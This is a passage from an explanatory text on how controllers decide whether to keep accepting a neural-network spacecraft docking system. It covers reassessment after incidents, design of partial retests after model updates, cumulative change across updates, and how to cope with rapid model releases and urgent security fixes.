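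**An incident** should reopen the question of whether to accept the system, but it doesn't always mean the earlier verdict was wrong. Suppose the controllers accepted the network knowing it would strike its target about once in 1,000 approaches. Even if that rate is correct, the chance of at least one collision in the first 400 approaches is 33%. The chance of two or more is only 6%, so a second collision in that period would be a good reason to doubt the rate. A single collision can still matter a great deal if nobody had anticipated its cause.

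After an incident, the programme should move the network back a stage and preserve its data and software for investigators. It should also quickly tell every controller what happened, because they will hear some version of it anyway. Jones and colleagues recommend that US space agencies document anomalies more thoroughly and share them more widely. Controllers can vote again once they have seen the findings, since a vote on the day of the incident would mostly reflect shock.

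Conditions can also change so slowly that nobody notices. McDermid and Parsons give the example of a farm vehicle that keeps taking the same route over rough ground until its wheels have turned the route into mud. Renewing acceptance on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, would help catch such changes.

### What a partial retest could cover

Repeating the full trial after every change would be slow. The trial has 800 approaches, 20 for each of 40 controllers. At half an hour each, they would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks on one simulator. Even with a simulator at each site, the largest site would need five weeks for its 20 controllers.

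A shorter retest would focus on what has changed. Engineers could run the old and new versions of the network on the same 2,000 stored approaches and find those where the two behave differently. If there were 60, the engineers would study them all, then give each controller five approaches in the simulator, three from those 60 and two in conditions known to cause errors. The largest site could finish in 50 hours.

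The retest should also include new prediction questions, many taken from the 60 approaches, because a controller who had learned what the old version would do may now be confidently wrong about the new one. All forty controllers should give a new verdict, including those who accepted the old version. In a community of thousands, a fresh random sample from several sites would be enough.

The programme needs to decide in advance which changes are too large for this shortcut. It might require a full trial if the two versions differ in more than 5% of approaches, if they ever differ in the last 50 metres, or if the controls or safety limits have changed. It should give little weight to the developers' description of an update as "minor", because retraining a neural network can change its behaviour almost anywhere, whereas in conventional software engineers can often trace which functions a change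 affects.

Small changes can also add up. If each update independently changes what the network does in 1% of approaches, twenty updates could change its behavior in about 18%, even though each was judged minor. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the last fully trialled version as well as its immediate predecessor.

### When new versions arrive every two weeks

AI developers now release models faster than most communities of operators could judge them. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The ten-week trial on one simulator would still have been running when the fourth model came out. The partial retest would just about keep up if the engineers needed almost no time to prepare it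 and every model passed.

Organisations can stay with one version that their operators have accepted and move to a new one perhaps once a year, after a full trial. They would miss some improvements, and they would need a supplier that keeps the old version available and unchanged.

Security fixes are harder to postpone, because attackers may exploit a known flaw before a trial ends. The organisation could install the fix at once but reduce the system's authority. The docking network would again need permission for each phase of an approach until the controllers had completed the retest.
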